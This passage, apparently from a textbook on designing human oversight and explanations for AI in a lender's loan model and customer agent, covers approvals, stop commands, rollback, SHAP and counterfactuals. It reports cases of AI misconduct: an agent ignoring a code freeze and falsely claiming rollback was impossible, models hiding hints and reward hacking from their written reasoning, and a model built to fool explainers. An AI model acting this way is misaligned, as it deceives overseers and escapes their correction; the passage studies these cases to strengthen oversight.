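A tester can now try to enter unapproved extensions and count how many the ledger accepts. This doesn't ensure that the supervisor thinks about the cost, but she can't approve an extension without the cost in front of her.

The draft also has a sentence about explanations:

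> The system shall give customers clear explanations that build trust.

This doesn't say which customers, what the explanation is about or when they get it. Trust is also the wrong target. Xu and colleagues include it among the aims of their explainability principle, but an applicant who receives a pleasant, false explanation may trust the lender more than one who learns that her postcode counted against her. A better target is whether she can find a mistake:

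> Within five working days of a request, the lender shall tell a refused applicant which recorded facts did most to cause the refusal, and what change in them would have led to approval.

To test this, the lender can give people sample letters along with the applicant's real documents. Some of the letters contain a wrong income or someone else's debt, and the lender counts how many readers find the mistake.

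### The lender's requirement sheet

The finished sheet has six requirements. The lender is invented and so are the thresholds, but each one could be tested.

| Requirement | Measure | Threshold | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Before the officer decides on a recommended refusal, the system shows the three inputs that lowered the score most, beside the documents they came from. | Sampled refusals in which the three inputs shown are the ones that matter most when a tester varies the inputs and reruns the model | At least 95 of 100 | Head of modelling |
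| 2. Officers' review removes more errors than it adds. | Wrong recommendations caught and sound ones rejected, during normal work | At least 50% of wrong ones caught, and at most 1% of sound ones rejected | Head of underwriting |
| 3. The head of lending can send all applications to manual underwriting with one command. | Time until the model's last recommendation, and unreviewed letters sent after that | At most 5 minutes, and no letters | Head of IT |
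| 4. The ledger rejects any extension by the agent that a supervisor hasn't approved after seeing the old and new total cost. | Unapproved test extensions that the ledger accepts | None of 500 | Ledger manager |
| 5. A supervisor can restore the old plan with one command, and the collection run skips the account until she has had an hour on duty to review the change. | Test changes, including interrupted ones, that she fully reverses within 10 minutes, and unreviewed accounts that the run collects from | 50 of 50 reversed, and none collected from | Head of collections |
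| 6. A refused applicant who asks can learn which recorded facts did most to cause the refusal, and what change would have led to approval. | Time to reply, and test readers who find a planted mistake | 5 working days, and at least 80% of readers | Head of customer service |

The thresholds in the second row come from the loan model's error rate. Catching half of the day's 60 wrong recommendations removes 30 errors, and rejecting 1% of the sound ones adds about 19, so the total falls from 60 to about 49. The lender might reasonably decide that 11 fewer errors a day isn't worth the officers' salaries, so it is better to do this calculation before hiring them.

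The other thresholds depend on whether the failure is in software or in a person. A ledger's permission check is ordinary software, so there is no good reason to accept even one unapproved extension. People will always miss some mistakes, so requiring officers to catch them all would only encourage someone to rig the test.

Each requirement has one owner, for the reason the hiring case showed. The owner needs enough money and authority to fix a failure, and shouldn't be the person who declares the test passed. The head of underwriting, for example, has an interest in finding that her officers are careful.

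The lender should also decide in advance what happens if the agent fails a requirement, because by launch day there will be pressure to lower the threshold. If it fails the fifth, the lender can take away its permission to change payment plans and let it draft changes for a supervisor to enter instead. That would be slower, but the agent could still answer customers' letters.

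## Building in the means to steer, stop and undo

Under the lender's requirement sheet, a supervisor must be able to reverse the agent's changes, and the head of lending must be able to switch off the loan model. The engineers still have to choose the mechanisms: limits, approvals, overrides, stops, ways of undoing changes, and handovers. The right choice depends largely on how much time a person has to intervene before a mistake does harm.

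### The time condition

Before a person can prevent harm, something has to alert her, she has to notice the alert, she has to decide what to do, and the system has to stop. These times add up, so she can prevent the harm only if:

*alert + noticing + decision + stopping < time until harm*

Suppose a software update makes the lender's agent start moving due dates to the wrong day, at its top speed of 30 accounts a minute. A monitoring program raises an alert after four minutes. The supervisor is on the phone and sees it three minutes later. She spends two minutes ruling out a false alarm, and the stop command needs another minute to take effect. By then ten minutes have passed and the agent has altered 300 accounts.

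If the ledger accepted at most 5 of the agent's changes a minute, the agent would alter only 50 accounts in those ten minutes instead of 300. If the supervisor needs a minute to check and restore each account, repairs would take her 50 minutes instead of five hours. A faster stop button would barely help, because stopping took only one of the ten minutes.

The figure of 50 assumes that the alert still comes after four minutes. If the monitoring program sends the alert only after counting 120 unusual changes, the alert comes after four minutes at the old speed but after 24 minutes at the new one. The whole response then takes half an hour, and the agent alters 150 accounts. The lender should therefore set the alert and the rate limit together, for example by basing the alert on the share of recent changes that look unusual.

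Faults also differ in how soon they cause harm. A wrong due date costs the customer nothing until the nightly collection run takes her money. If the run starts at midnight, the lender has four hours to respond to a fault at 8 p.m. but only five minutes if it happens at 11:55. The lender's fifth requirement removes this deadline by making the run skip unreviewed accounts. A wrong message is harder to deal with because it can do harm as soon as the customer reads it.

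### Limits on scope, value and rate

A scope limit sets which accounts and tools an agent can use, a value limit sets how large each change can be, and a rate limit sets how many changes it can make in a given time. These limits suit fast actions because they work when nobody is watching.

These controls make the lender's agent somewhat slower and less flexible. If the agent makes 1,200 changes over a busy eight hours, it averages 2.5 a minute, so a limit of five a minute rarely delays anyone. But if a local employer closes and 600 customers write within an hour, the agent needs two hours to work through their requests. A supervisor could raise the limit for the day, as long as the agent can't raise it itself.

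Small actions can also add up to a large one. If the lender forbids the agent to move a due date by more than 30 days, the agent might still move the same date three times. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a similar problem at Anthropic, whose Claude model ran a vending machine in the company's office and repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost. A limit on the size of each sale wouldn't have prevented this, but a minimum price or a cap on monthly losses could have. When a later version ran a machine at the Wall Street Journal, it lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation.

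Limits on an AI system's scope fail when they allow more than they appear to. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users write rules for which commands it may run without asking. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about half of active command-line users had written such rules by June 2026, and many of the rules allowed any Python program. A Python program can do almost anything on a computer, so these rules allowed nearly every tool, even if the user thought she had allowed only one.

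Replit's code freeze failed because it was only an instruction. The lender should therefore build its limits into the ledger, which can reject a change regardless of why the agent attempted it.

### Approval before consequential actions

An approval step holds an action until a person agrees to it. The action can't cause harm while the person decides, so approval suits actions that can wait and are hard to reverse. The lender also uses it for loan extensions, where the stakes are high and mistakes are hard to spot later. If the agent proposes 40 extensions a day and a supervisor spends three minutes on each, the reviews take two hours a day, and customers who write at night wait until morning.

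Her approval has to apply to the exact change. She might read the agent's summary and approve an extension of 12 months, and the agent might then enter 24. The ledger should show her the actual entry before she approves it and reject any other. It should also treat silence as a refusal, so that an extension can't go through without her decision just because an hour has passed.

Most developers require user approval only for riskier steps. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents. Some coding agents ask the user to confirm before they edit files or run commands, while some browser agents ask only before steps such as logging in or paying. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, does not ask for such confirmation once the user has given it a task.

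#### Approval fatigue

People tend to pay less attention to each approval request as the requests pile up. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. A better test is whether they refuse the commands they should refuse.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, showed them one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

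Anthropic ran the same commands through its auto mode, in which a separate program checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers had caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, so also requiring their approval would have added very little. People might do better if auto mode left them fewer prompts to review, but the experiment didn't test that.

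The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than developers protecting their own data. That could explain why they caught so few commands, but not why they did worse later in a session. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found that 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work.

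Anthropic has an interest in agents that run longer without interruption, and in August 2026 it made auto mode the default on several of its plans. It still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems. The lender could divide the work similarly, with an automated check on due dates and a person approving extensions. If a supervisor also had to approve all 1,200 daily changes, they could easily approve the 40 extensions without examining them properly.

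### Overrides that change the outcome

An officer's override helps the applicant only if the rest of the lender's software acts on it. Suppose the program that prints letters copies the model's recommendations at noon. If an officer overturns a refusal at two o'clock, her screen shows the correction, but the applicant still receives a refusal. In Liu and Xu's example, a physician who disputes an AI diagnosis must be able to change it, and the system must then use her version.

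An override also has to last. If a supervisor restores a customer's due date on Monday, the agent might move it again on Tuesday after processing the same letter. The ledger can prevent this by locking any field that a supervisor has corrected, but someone then has to unlock the field when the customer's circumstances change. A tester should follow an overridden case through to the resulting letter or bank payment, since the screen may show only what the officer typed.

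Liu and Xu would allocate authority by risk. AI could make low-risk decisions alone and propose moderate-risk decisions under human supervision, but it would only support people in making high-risk decisions. This is a sensible starting point, but it leaves out reversibility. Approving a loan and refusing one are both high-stakes decisions, but the lender can reconsider a refusal next week, while it can hardly get back money it has paid out. A late override therefore helps much more with a wrong refusal than with a wrong approval.

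### Pausing and stopping

A pause prevents the agent from starting anything new but keeps its unfinished work so it can resume. A stop ends the work, and the engineers must make sure it ends in a safe state. When the agent replaces a customer's payment plan, for example, the ledger can treat cancelling the old plan and entering the new one as a single transaction, which either completes or leaves everything as it was. The supervisor can then stop the agent at any moment without leaving the customer with no plan. Outgoing messages need a separate arrangement, such as an outbox that the stop command freezes.

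The stop also has to work without the agent's cooperation. If the supervisor types "stop" into the agent's chat window, she is relying on the agent to obey. It is safer for the stop command to withdraw the agent's access to the ledger and the mail server, and to discard any changes still in the queue. The drawback is that customers in the middle of a conversation get no reply until someone takes over.

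Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents in their index. They found none for four agents that run autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. They relied on public information up to the end of 2025 and didn't test the agents' behaviour, so the documented controls may not work well, and agents without them may still have a way to be stopped.

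Some business platforms only let a customer stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. This is much better than nothing, but it could slow the supervisor down. If she suspects a mistake in a few accounts, she will hesitate to cut off every borrower and might take ten minutes to decide instead of two. The lender should let her stop one type of action, such as changes to due dates, while the agent continues to answer questions.

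#### Watching instead of approving

Some users stop approving each action and instead interrupt the agent when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found signs of this in Claude Code. Newer users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the time between the agent starting work and stopping.

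Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving actions beforehand to stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but users also interrupted for reasons other than preventing harm. In 32% of cases they were supplying missing technical context or corrections, in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. Anthropic adds that experienced users may simply take on harder tasks, which need more input.

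The time condition also applies here. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so a user who looks away for a minute will miss most turns entirely. Interruption is more useful for long turns, and by early January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes. Software is also easier to oversee than lending, because a developer can run the code to see whether it works, while a supervisor at the lender has no similar test of whether a customer will be able to afford a payment plan.

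Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Its later experiment on approval fatigue supports that advice. But neither study gives the lender a reason to stop requiring approval for the few actions that are both serious and hard to reverse.

### Undoing and compensating

Rollback restores an earlier state, so it suits fast actions whose effects the lender can reverse before they do much harm. Rollback requires the ledger to keep every previous version of a payment plan and record which changes the agent made.

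Undoing a mistake is hard mainly because other things happen after it. Suppose the agent wrongly lowers a customer's monthly payment from 300 to 200, and she pays the 200. If the supervisor only restores the old plan, her account will be 100 short and she may be charged a late fee. The rollback also has to cancel any late fee and give her time to pay the difference. The lender should practise this on test accounts, partly because an agent can be wrong about whether a rollback is possible. Replit's agent told its user that one was impossible when it wasn't.

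Sometimes nobody can restore the earlier state, and the lender can only compensate for the harm. If a wrong payment has overdrawn a customer's bank account, the lender can refund the money and the bank's charges, correct her credit record and write to apologise, but it can't undo the week in which she had no money for rent. Being able to compensate customers later is therefore a poor reason to skip a check that would have prevented the harm.

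Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public interface are irreversible. The estimate comes from a sample of nearly a million actions, which Claude classified. Almost half of them were in software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which the lender's agent does throughout the day.

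The lender can make messages partly reversible by delaying them. If each one waits in the outbox for 15 minutes, a supervisor who needs 10 minutes to respond can stop the first wrong message before it leaves. Customers who write by email will hardly notice the delay. In a live chat it would be very annoying, so the lender might instead limit the agent to answers that can't commit anyone to a payment.

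### Handing over to a person or a simpler system

A car on a motorway can't wait for human approval, and cutting its power wouldn't stop it safely. Road regulators have therefore had to specify how an automated system hands over control and what happens if no one takes over. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car for a driver who remains available. It came into force in January 2021, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 157*.

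In the copy that MarkLines reproduces, the driver can override the system at any time. When she has to take over, the car issues a transition demand, and any on-board screen in use for other activities must switch off immediately. If she doesn't respond properly, the car must be able to stop by itself. The screen rule shortens the time she needs to notice the alert, but it wouldn't have helped in Tempe, where the operator was watching her own phone.

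Higher speeds make the time condition harder to meet. Suppose a driver needs ten seconds to look up, understand the road ahead and take the wheel. At 60 km/h, the regulation's original speed limit, the car travels 167 metres in that time. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, amendments in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h. At that speed the car travels 361 metres in ten seconds, so it would have to detect the problem more than twice as far away to give the driver the same time. The amendments also added provisions on minimal-risk manoeuvres, such as bringing the car to a standstill when the driver doesn't take over.

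Newer rules cover cars with no driver to take over. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that in June the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. Manufacturers must run a safety management system and present a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The evidence has to be stronger here because no one in the car can correct a mistake. GlobalAutoRegs notes that drafters were still amending the fallback requirements in the final version.

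The lender has more time than a driver, but it also needs a plan for when nobody responds. If the agent hands a conversation to a collector after the office has closed, the collection run should skip that account too. The lender must also decide what triggers a handover. Anthropic has Claude Code return to manual approval after auto mode blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The lender could pass a case to a collector once the ledger rejects three of the agent's changes.

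Handing the loan model's work over to people would be harder. Suppose 25 officers each work seven hours a day and need 20 minutes to underwrite an application by hand. They can decide 525 applications a day, while 2,000 arrive. After two days, nearly 3,000 applicants are waiting. The lender could use a simple scorecard for the clearest cases and leave the rest to the officers, but it would have to build and test the scorecard in advance.

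### Matching mechanisms to actions

Speed and reversibility narrow the choice of mechanism, and high stakes can justify a stricter one.

| Action | Example at the lender | Main mechanisms | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and reversible | Moving a due date | Rate limit, stop command and rollback | Nobody notices before the money moves |
| Fast and irreversible | Sending a message | Limits on content, and a delay where possible | A harmful message stays within the limits |
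| Slow and reversible | Recommending a refusal, until the letter goes out | Override by an officer | Other software ignores the override |
| Slow and irreversible | Paying out a loan | Approval beforehand | The officer approves out of habit |

When an action is irreversible and too urgent to wait for a person, as when an airbag deploys, the system's limits and automatic fallbacks have to be good enough without human intervention.

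### The objection to Article 14

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, rests on the naive assumptions that people can follow an AI agent's behaviour in real time and that halting and reversing its actions is technically feasible.

One objection to kill switches is that they depend on triggering events someone must specify in advance, which is often impossible when an agent works in unfamiliar situations. This is a good reason not to rely only on automatic triggers. But a supervisor can press a stop button when she notices that something has gone wrong, even if nobody predicted the failure. A rate limit reduces the damage done before she notices.

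Gardhouse and colleagues support the broader claim about feasibility with two theoretical papers on shutting agents down, not with tests of products in use. The 20 agents with a documented pause or stop suggest that today's products can usually be halted. It is less certain that they halt in a safe state, as Article 14 also requires, because that depends partly on the ledgers, mail servers and other software they work with.

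The objection is stronger for reversal. A rollback needs a safe state to return to, and an agent that buys goods or posts messages on other companies' websites may leave changes that its user can't undo. However, Article 14 requires that people be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output, and it qualifies its requirements with the words "as appropriate and proportionate", so it doesn't require every action to be reversible. A provider could reasonably argue that it complies by making the agent wait for approval before doing anything irreversible.

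This can be expensive, and Gardhouse and colleagues warn that oversight may undermine the main reason for using an agent, its ability to work on its own. The lender's costs are low because only 40 extensions a day need approval. A company whose agent mostly took irreversible actions might spend as much on approvals as it saved, leaving little reason to use the agent.

They also identify a gap in the Act, which requires providers to design oversight measures but doesn't clearly require deployers to use all of them. HubSpot Breeze shows how this could matter. Staufer and colleagues report that it requires approval by default, but that agents with automatic triggers can run without approval. A deployer could buy a system with a good approval step and turn that step off, while still having a competent supervisor on staff.

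The lender's supervisor can't follow the agent in real time at 30 changes a minute, and even at 5 a minute she has only 12 seconds for each. To undo a wrong due date, she needs a record of what the agent changed, with the unusual changes at the top and the customer's original request beside it, but she doesn't need to follow the model's internal calculations.

Many agents may not provide that record. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 show detailed traces of their actions and reasoning, and another 6 show only a summary of the reasoning. For many of the business platforms, the researchers couldn't tell from public information whether customers can monitor individual runs. If the lender bought one of these, its own ledger would need to record every change, or its supervisors would have only the agent's account of what it had done.

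## Building in explanations

A log of the agent's changes shows a supervisor what happened to an account, but it doesn't show a loan officer or a refused applicant why the loan model recommended a refusal. Koch and Fortes Rey advise designers to settle the purpose of an explanation early, because the purpose determines what data the system has to collect. It also affects the choice of model. The lender can use an interpretable model, whose calculation is itself the explanation, or an opaque model with a post-hoc explanation of each output.

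### A score that people can add up

The scorecard below is invented and shorter than a real one. An applicant needs 60 points out of 100.

| Item | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | Under 1,500: 0 points | 1,500 to 2,999: 15 | 3,000 or more: 30 |
| Debt payments as a share of income | Over 40%: 0 points | 20% to 40%: 15 | Under 20%: 30 |
| Missed payments in the last two years | Two or more: 0 points | One: 10 | None: 25 |
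| Time in current job | Under 1 year: 0 points | 1 year to under 5: 8 | 5 years or more: 15 |

One applicant earns 2,400 a month and spends 1,080 of it, or 45%, on debt payments. She hasn't missed a payment and has been in her job for two years. She scores 15 + 0 + 25 + 8 = 48, which is 12 points short of the 60 she needs.

Anyone with the table can see what would have changed the result. If she cut her debt payments by 120 a month, they would be 40% of her income and her score would be 63. Another three years in her job would add only 7 points. And if her payslip shows that she really earns 3,200, the officer can redo the sum and get 78.

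This explanation is faithful because it is the calculation that produced the score. The score can still be a poor one if the lender chose bad items or gave them the wrong points. The scorecard is also only as clear as its inputs. If one line were "risk rating from a data broker", the officer could still add up the points, but she couldn't explain the rating.

An interpretable model can also roughly explain an opaque one. *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025), a review of how designers present explanations, describes methods that use a decision tree to approximate a complex model as a chain of if-then rules. Suppose the lender builds such a tree and it agrees with the loan model on 95% of applications. On the other 5%, or 100 applications a day, the tree explains a recommendation that the model didn't make. Cynthia Rudin raises this mismatch as a general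 objection to post-hoc explanations. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, the lender could use the explanation and wouldn't need the model.

The lender should therefore try the scorecard first. In the earlier comparison it made only four more mistakes a day than the opaque model. Post-hoc methods make more sense when the inputs are photographs or free text, or when the lender has bought a model it can't replace.

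### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

Many post-hoc methods estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. LIME, for example, makes many slightly altered copies of one application, runs the model on all of them, and fits a simple model to the results. The simple model's weights show which inputs mattered for applications similar to that one.

The other widely used method, SHAP, is based on the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's 1953 work on how cooperating players should divide their winnings. SHAP treats the model's inputs, also called features, as the players. It divides among them the difference between the model's prediction for this applicant and its average prediction.

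Suppose a model uses only income and debt. It predicts a 10% risk of default when it knows neither, 16% when it knows the applicant's income, 22% when it knows her debt, and 34% when it knows both. The two features together have added 24 percentage points, and how much each one added depends on which comes first:

- If income comes first, it adds 6 points (from 10 to 16) and debt then adds 18 (from 16 to 34).
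- If debt comes first, it adds 12 points (from 10 to 22) and income then adds 12 (from 22 to 34).

Shapley's rule averages over the possible orders. Income receives (6 + 12) ÷ 2 = 9 points and debt receives (18 + 12) ÷ 2 = 15, for a total of 24.

For a model with *n* features, the share of feature *i* is:

> φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group *S* of features that doesn't contain *i*. The term v(S) is the model's prediction given only the features in *S*, so the second bracket is the change in the prediction when *i* is added to that group. The first bracket is the weight on that change, equal to the fraction of all feature orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With two features, each weight is one half, which gives the averages above.

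Shapley proved that only this rule meets a short list of reasonable conditions. For example, the shares must add up to the total, and a feature that never changes the prediction must get a share of zero. But a single number per feature doesn't show how features combine. On their own, income adds 6 points and debt adds 12, which makes 18. The remaining 6 come from having a low income and a large debt together, and Shapley's rule splits them equally. An officer who sees "income 9, debt 15" can't tell that the combination mattered.

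#### What "unknown" means

Most models can't run if an applicant's debt is missing, so SHAP substitutes other applicants' debts and averages the predictions. It can draw these debts from all applicants, or only from those who resemble that applicant in the features already given to the model.

This choice can change the explanation. Suppose the model ignores postcode, but people in her postcode tend to have low incomes. If SHAP draws from all applicants, postcode gets no share, because changing it never changes the prediction. If SHAP draws from similar applicants, postcode gets a share because it carries information about income. Chen, Janizek and colleagues, including two of SHAP's inventors, argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that neither answer is wrong. They recommend drawing from all applicants to explain what the model does, as in lending, and from similar applicants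 to learn about the world from data.

The amount of computation also grows quickly with the number of features. Twenty features form over a million groups, and 400 would require more evaluations than any computer could finish. Shortcuts exist for some kinds of model, such as decision trees, but for others SHAP estimates the shares from a sample of groups. If the sample is small, the lender could run the method twice on the same application and get different lists of the top three reasons.

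### What the applicant could change

Suppose the lender approves anyone with a predicted risk of 20% or less. The applicant with a 34% risk learns that debt accounts for 15 points. She might conclude that paying off her debts would bring her down to 19% and get her the loan.

The attribution doesn't support that conclusion. The 15 points for her debt come from comparing it with a mixture of other people's debts, averaged over cases where the model is given her income and cases where it isn't. To find out what the model would predict if she owed 9,000 instead of 12,000, the lender has to run it with 9,000.

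A counterfactual explanation does this directly by looking for a small change to the inputs that would have changed the result. The lender tries different debt amounts, finds that the predicted risk reaches 20% at 7,000, and tells her that she would have qualified if she had owed 5,000 less. An applicant can act on that explanation, and it is close to what the EU's Court of Justice suggested might be enough in the case about the mobile phone contract.

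There are usually many changes that would turn a loan applicant's rejection into an approval. She might qualify with a higher income, or with a slightly higher income and slightly less debt. Cappuccio and colleagues mention a method called DiCE that generates several of these counterfactuals, so that people can see more than one way to reach the outcome they want. The lender still has to remove the ones that applicants can't act on, such as "You would have qualified if you were ten years older", which is true of some models.

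A single change in an applicant's circumstances can also affect several inputs at once. On the scorecard above, an applicant who raised her income from 2,400 to 3,000 would gain 15 points for income, and another 15 because the same debt payments would fall to 36% of her income. If she got the higher income by changing jobs, she would lose 8 points for time in her job. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) warn that explanations of this kind assume a clear link between a feature and something a person can do. They add that a lender has to decide which features to mention, and so gains some power over what applicants try.

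A counterfactual can also become outdated. If the lender retrains the model in March, an applicant who spent the winter paying off 5,000 may find that she now needs to pay off 6,000. The lender could promise to honour its stated conditions for six months. It would then have to make a few loans it no longer wants to make, but the advice is of little use without such a promise.

### How faithful the explanations are

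The scorecard's explanation is necessarily faithful, but a post-hoc method could highlight the wrong inputs without anyone noticing. Researchers have found three main reasons to worry about post-hoc methods.

Explanation methods often explain the same prediction differently. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had run into such disagreements at work. The researchers then compared six popular methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on several datasets, one of them about credit. The methods frequently disagreed about which features mattered most, and sometimes about whether a feature had raised or lowered the prediction. Practitioners had no principled way to choose between the results, and some picked the method they knew best.

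Some explanations hardly depend on the model they are meant to explain. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods that highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classifier. They replaced the classifier's learned weights with random numbers and generated the highlights again. The highlights from some methods changed, as they should, but those from others, such as guided backpropagation, looked almost the same because the method was mostly tracing the edges of objects. Someone who checked only whether the highlights looked sensible would have missed this problem.

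A dishonest lender could also manipulate the explanation. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built a model that predicted reoffending purely from race. LIME and SHAP test a model on altered records, which often don't resemble any real person's. The model detected these records and switched to a rule based on a harmless feature. The explanations often identified that feature as the basis for the predictions, while the model still used race to make predictions about real people. The method fooled LIME more reliably than SHAP.

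A lender may not need to go to the effort of cheating on that scale. If three respectable methods give three different lists of reasons, the lender can send the applicant the list least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this freedom makes post-hoc explanations a poor safeguard when the explainer and the recipient have opposing interests.

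#### The reply from defenders

Defenders of these methods point out that two explanations can differ without either being false. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) showed in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight popular methods all approximate the model with a simpler one, but over different neighbourhoods and with different measures of error. LIME might describe the effect of large changes to many inputs, while another method describes the effect of tiny changes around one application. On this view, the fault lies with people who ask for "the explanation" without saying what question it should answer.

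In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) also question the randomisation tests, arguing that the result depends partly on the task. If the object fills most of the picture, a good method will highlight it both before and after the weights are scrambled, and so will seem to fail. This is a fair criticism of the test, but there is still little reason to use a method that has passed no test.

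Theoretical results since then are fairly discouraging for attribution. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that for reasonably flexible models, methods like SHAP can do no better than random guessing at some simple questions, such as whether the prediction would rise or fall if a feature changed slightly. The paper suggests defining the question precisely and running the model enough times to answer it. Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) constructed small models in which a feature that is irrelevant to the prediction gets a larger Shapley value than one that matters. A follow-up, *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (Letoffe, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2025), changes the definition of v(S) to avoid these cases.

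These results show what can happen, but not how often SHAP misleads a lender with an ordinary model. The field also lacks a common, precise definition of a good explanation, according to Cappuccio and colleagues, and most work relies on researchers' intuitions instead.

The lender can still protect itself with little effort. It should choose one method before seeing any results and use it for every applicant. It should also check the explanations against the model, which is the first requirement on its sheet. An outside auditor should be able to run the model on real applications too, because a list of explanations from the lender wouldn't reveal a trick like Slack and colleagues'.

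### Explaining what a language model did

Shapley values don't help much with the lender's agent. Its input is a conversation of perhaps 2,000 words, and a supervisor wouldn't learn much from knowing that the word "payday" received 4% of the credit for a changed due date. She has three other kinds of evidence: the sources the agent cites, the record of its actions, and the reasoning it writes out.

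**Cited sources** let a person check a claim. If the agent tells a customer that she can postpone one payment a year and cites section 4 of the lender's hardship policy, the supervisor can read section 4 to confirm it. The citation doesn't show that the agent used section 4, because a model can produce an answer first and find a matching document afterwards. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness Is Not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, reported that up to 57% of citations in their tests were unfaithful in this sense. This may not matter to the customer, because she needs the agent's answer to match the policy, and the supervisor can check that without knowing how the agent produced it.

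**Action records** are the most reliable of the three if other software writes them. The ledger can record that the agent moved a due date from the 3rd to the 28th at 20:14, after opening a particular message. The agent can't misreport this because it doesn't write the entry. But the record shows only what happened and in what order. To find out why, an engineer can copy the case into a test system, delete the sentence in which the customer mentions her payday, and run the agent again. The agent's output varies between runs, so the engineer has to repeat the test. If the agent moves the date in 19 of 20 runs with the sentence and in 2 of 20 without it, the sentence almost certainly made the difference.

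**Stated reasoning**, often called a chain of thought, is the text that many models write before they answer. It reads like a full account of the decision, so people are tempted to use it as one.

#### What the stated reasoning leaves out

Anthropic measured how often a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured option C or an answer left in the question's hidden formatting. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had presumably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint.

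Claude 3.7 Sonnet left the hint out of its reasoning in about 75% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in about 61%. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left the hint out, so a supervisor can't treat length and detail as signs of honesty.

In a second experiment, models were trained in settings where they could earn a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. They learned to exploit the flaw in over 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. If the lender trained its agent to close as many cases as possible, the agent might learn to close them by discouraging customers, while mentioning only their budgets in its reasoning.

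An explanation that the model writes after answering may also misdescribe how it reached the answer. Another Anthropic team, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), traced the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model described the method taught in school, in which you carry the one.

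Stated reasoning may be more useful than these figures suggest. A model can use a hint such as "the professor said C" without writing anything down, because the hint takes no working out. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind gave models tasks too hard to do without written reasoning, and the models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor unless the researchers gave them substantial help. By this argument, the reasoning is more informative when the agent works out a six-month payment schedule than when it makes a quick choice that might rest on a customer's name or dialect.

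These studies all date from 2025, so their figures may not hold for newer models.

The lender can therefore use the agent's stated reasoning to find problems, but not to rule them out. The supervisor should investigate if the reasoning includes a remark that a customer "seems unlikely to complain", but she learns very little from finding nothing suspicious. For the same reason, the lender shouldn't copy the agent's reasoning into a letter as the official grounds for refusing a new payment plan. It would do better to write the grounds into fixed rules, have the ledger check each request against them, and report which rule the request failed.

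### The reasons US lenders must give

American law has required lenders to explain refusals since long before anyone used neural networks for credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the rule in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

According to the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either give specific reasons, including the principal ones, or tell her that she can ask for them within 60 days. It isn't enough to say that she failed to reach a qualifying score or that the lender followed its internal policies.

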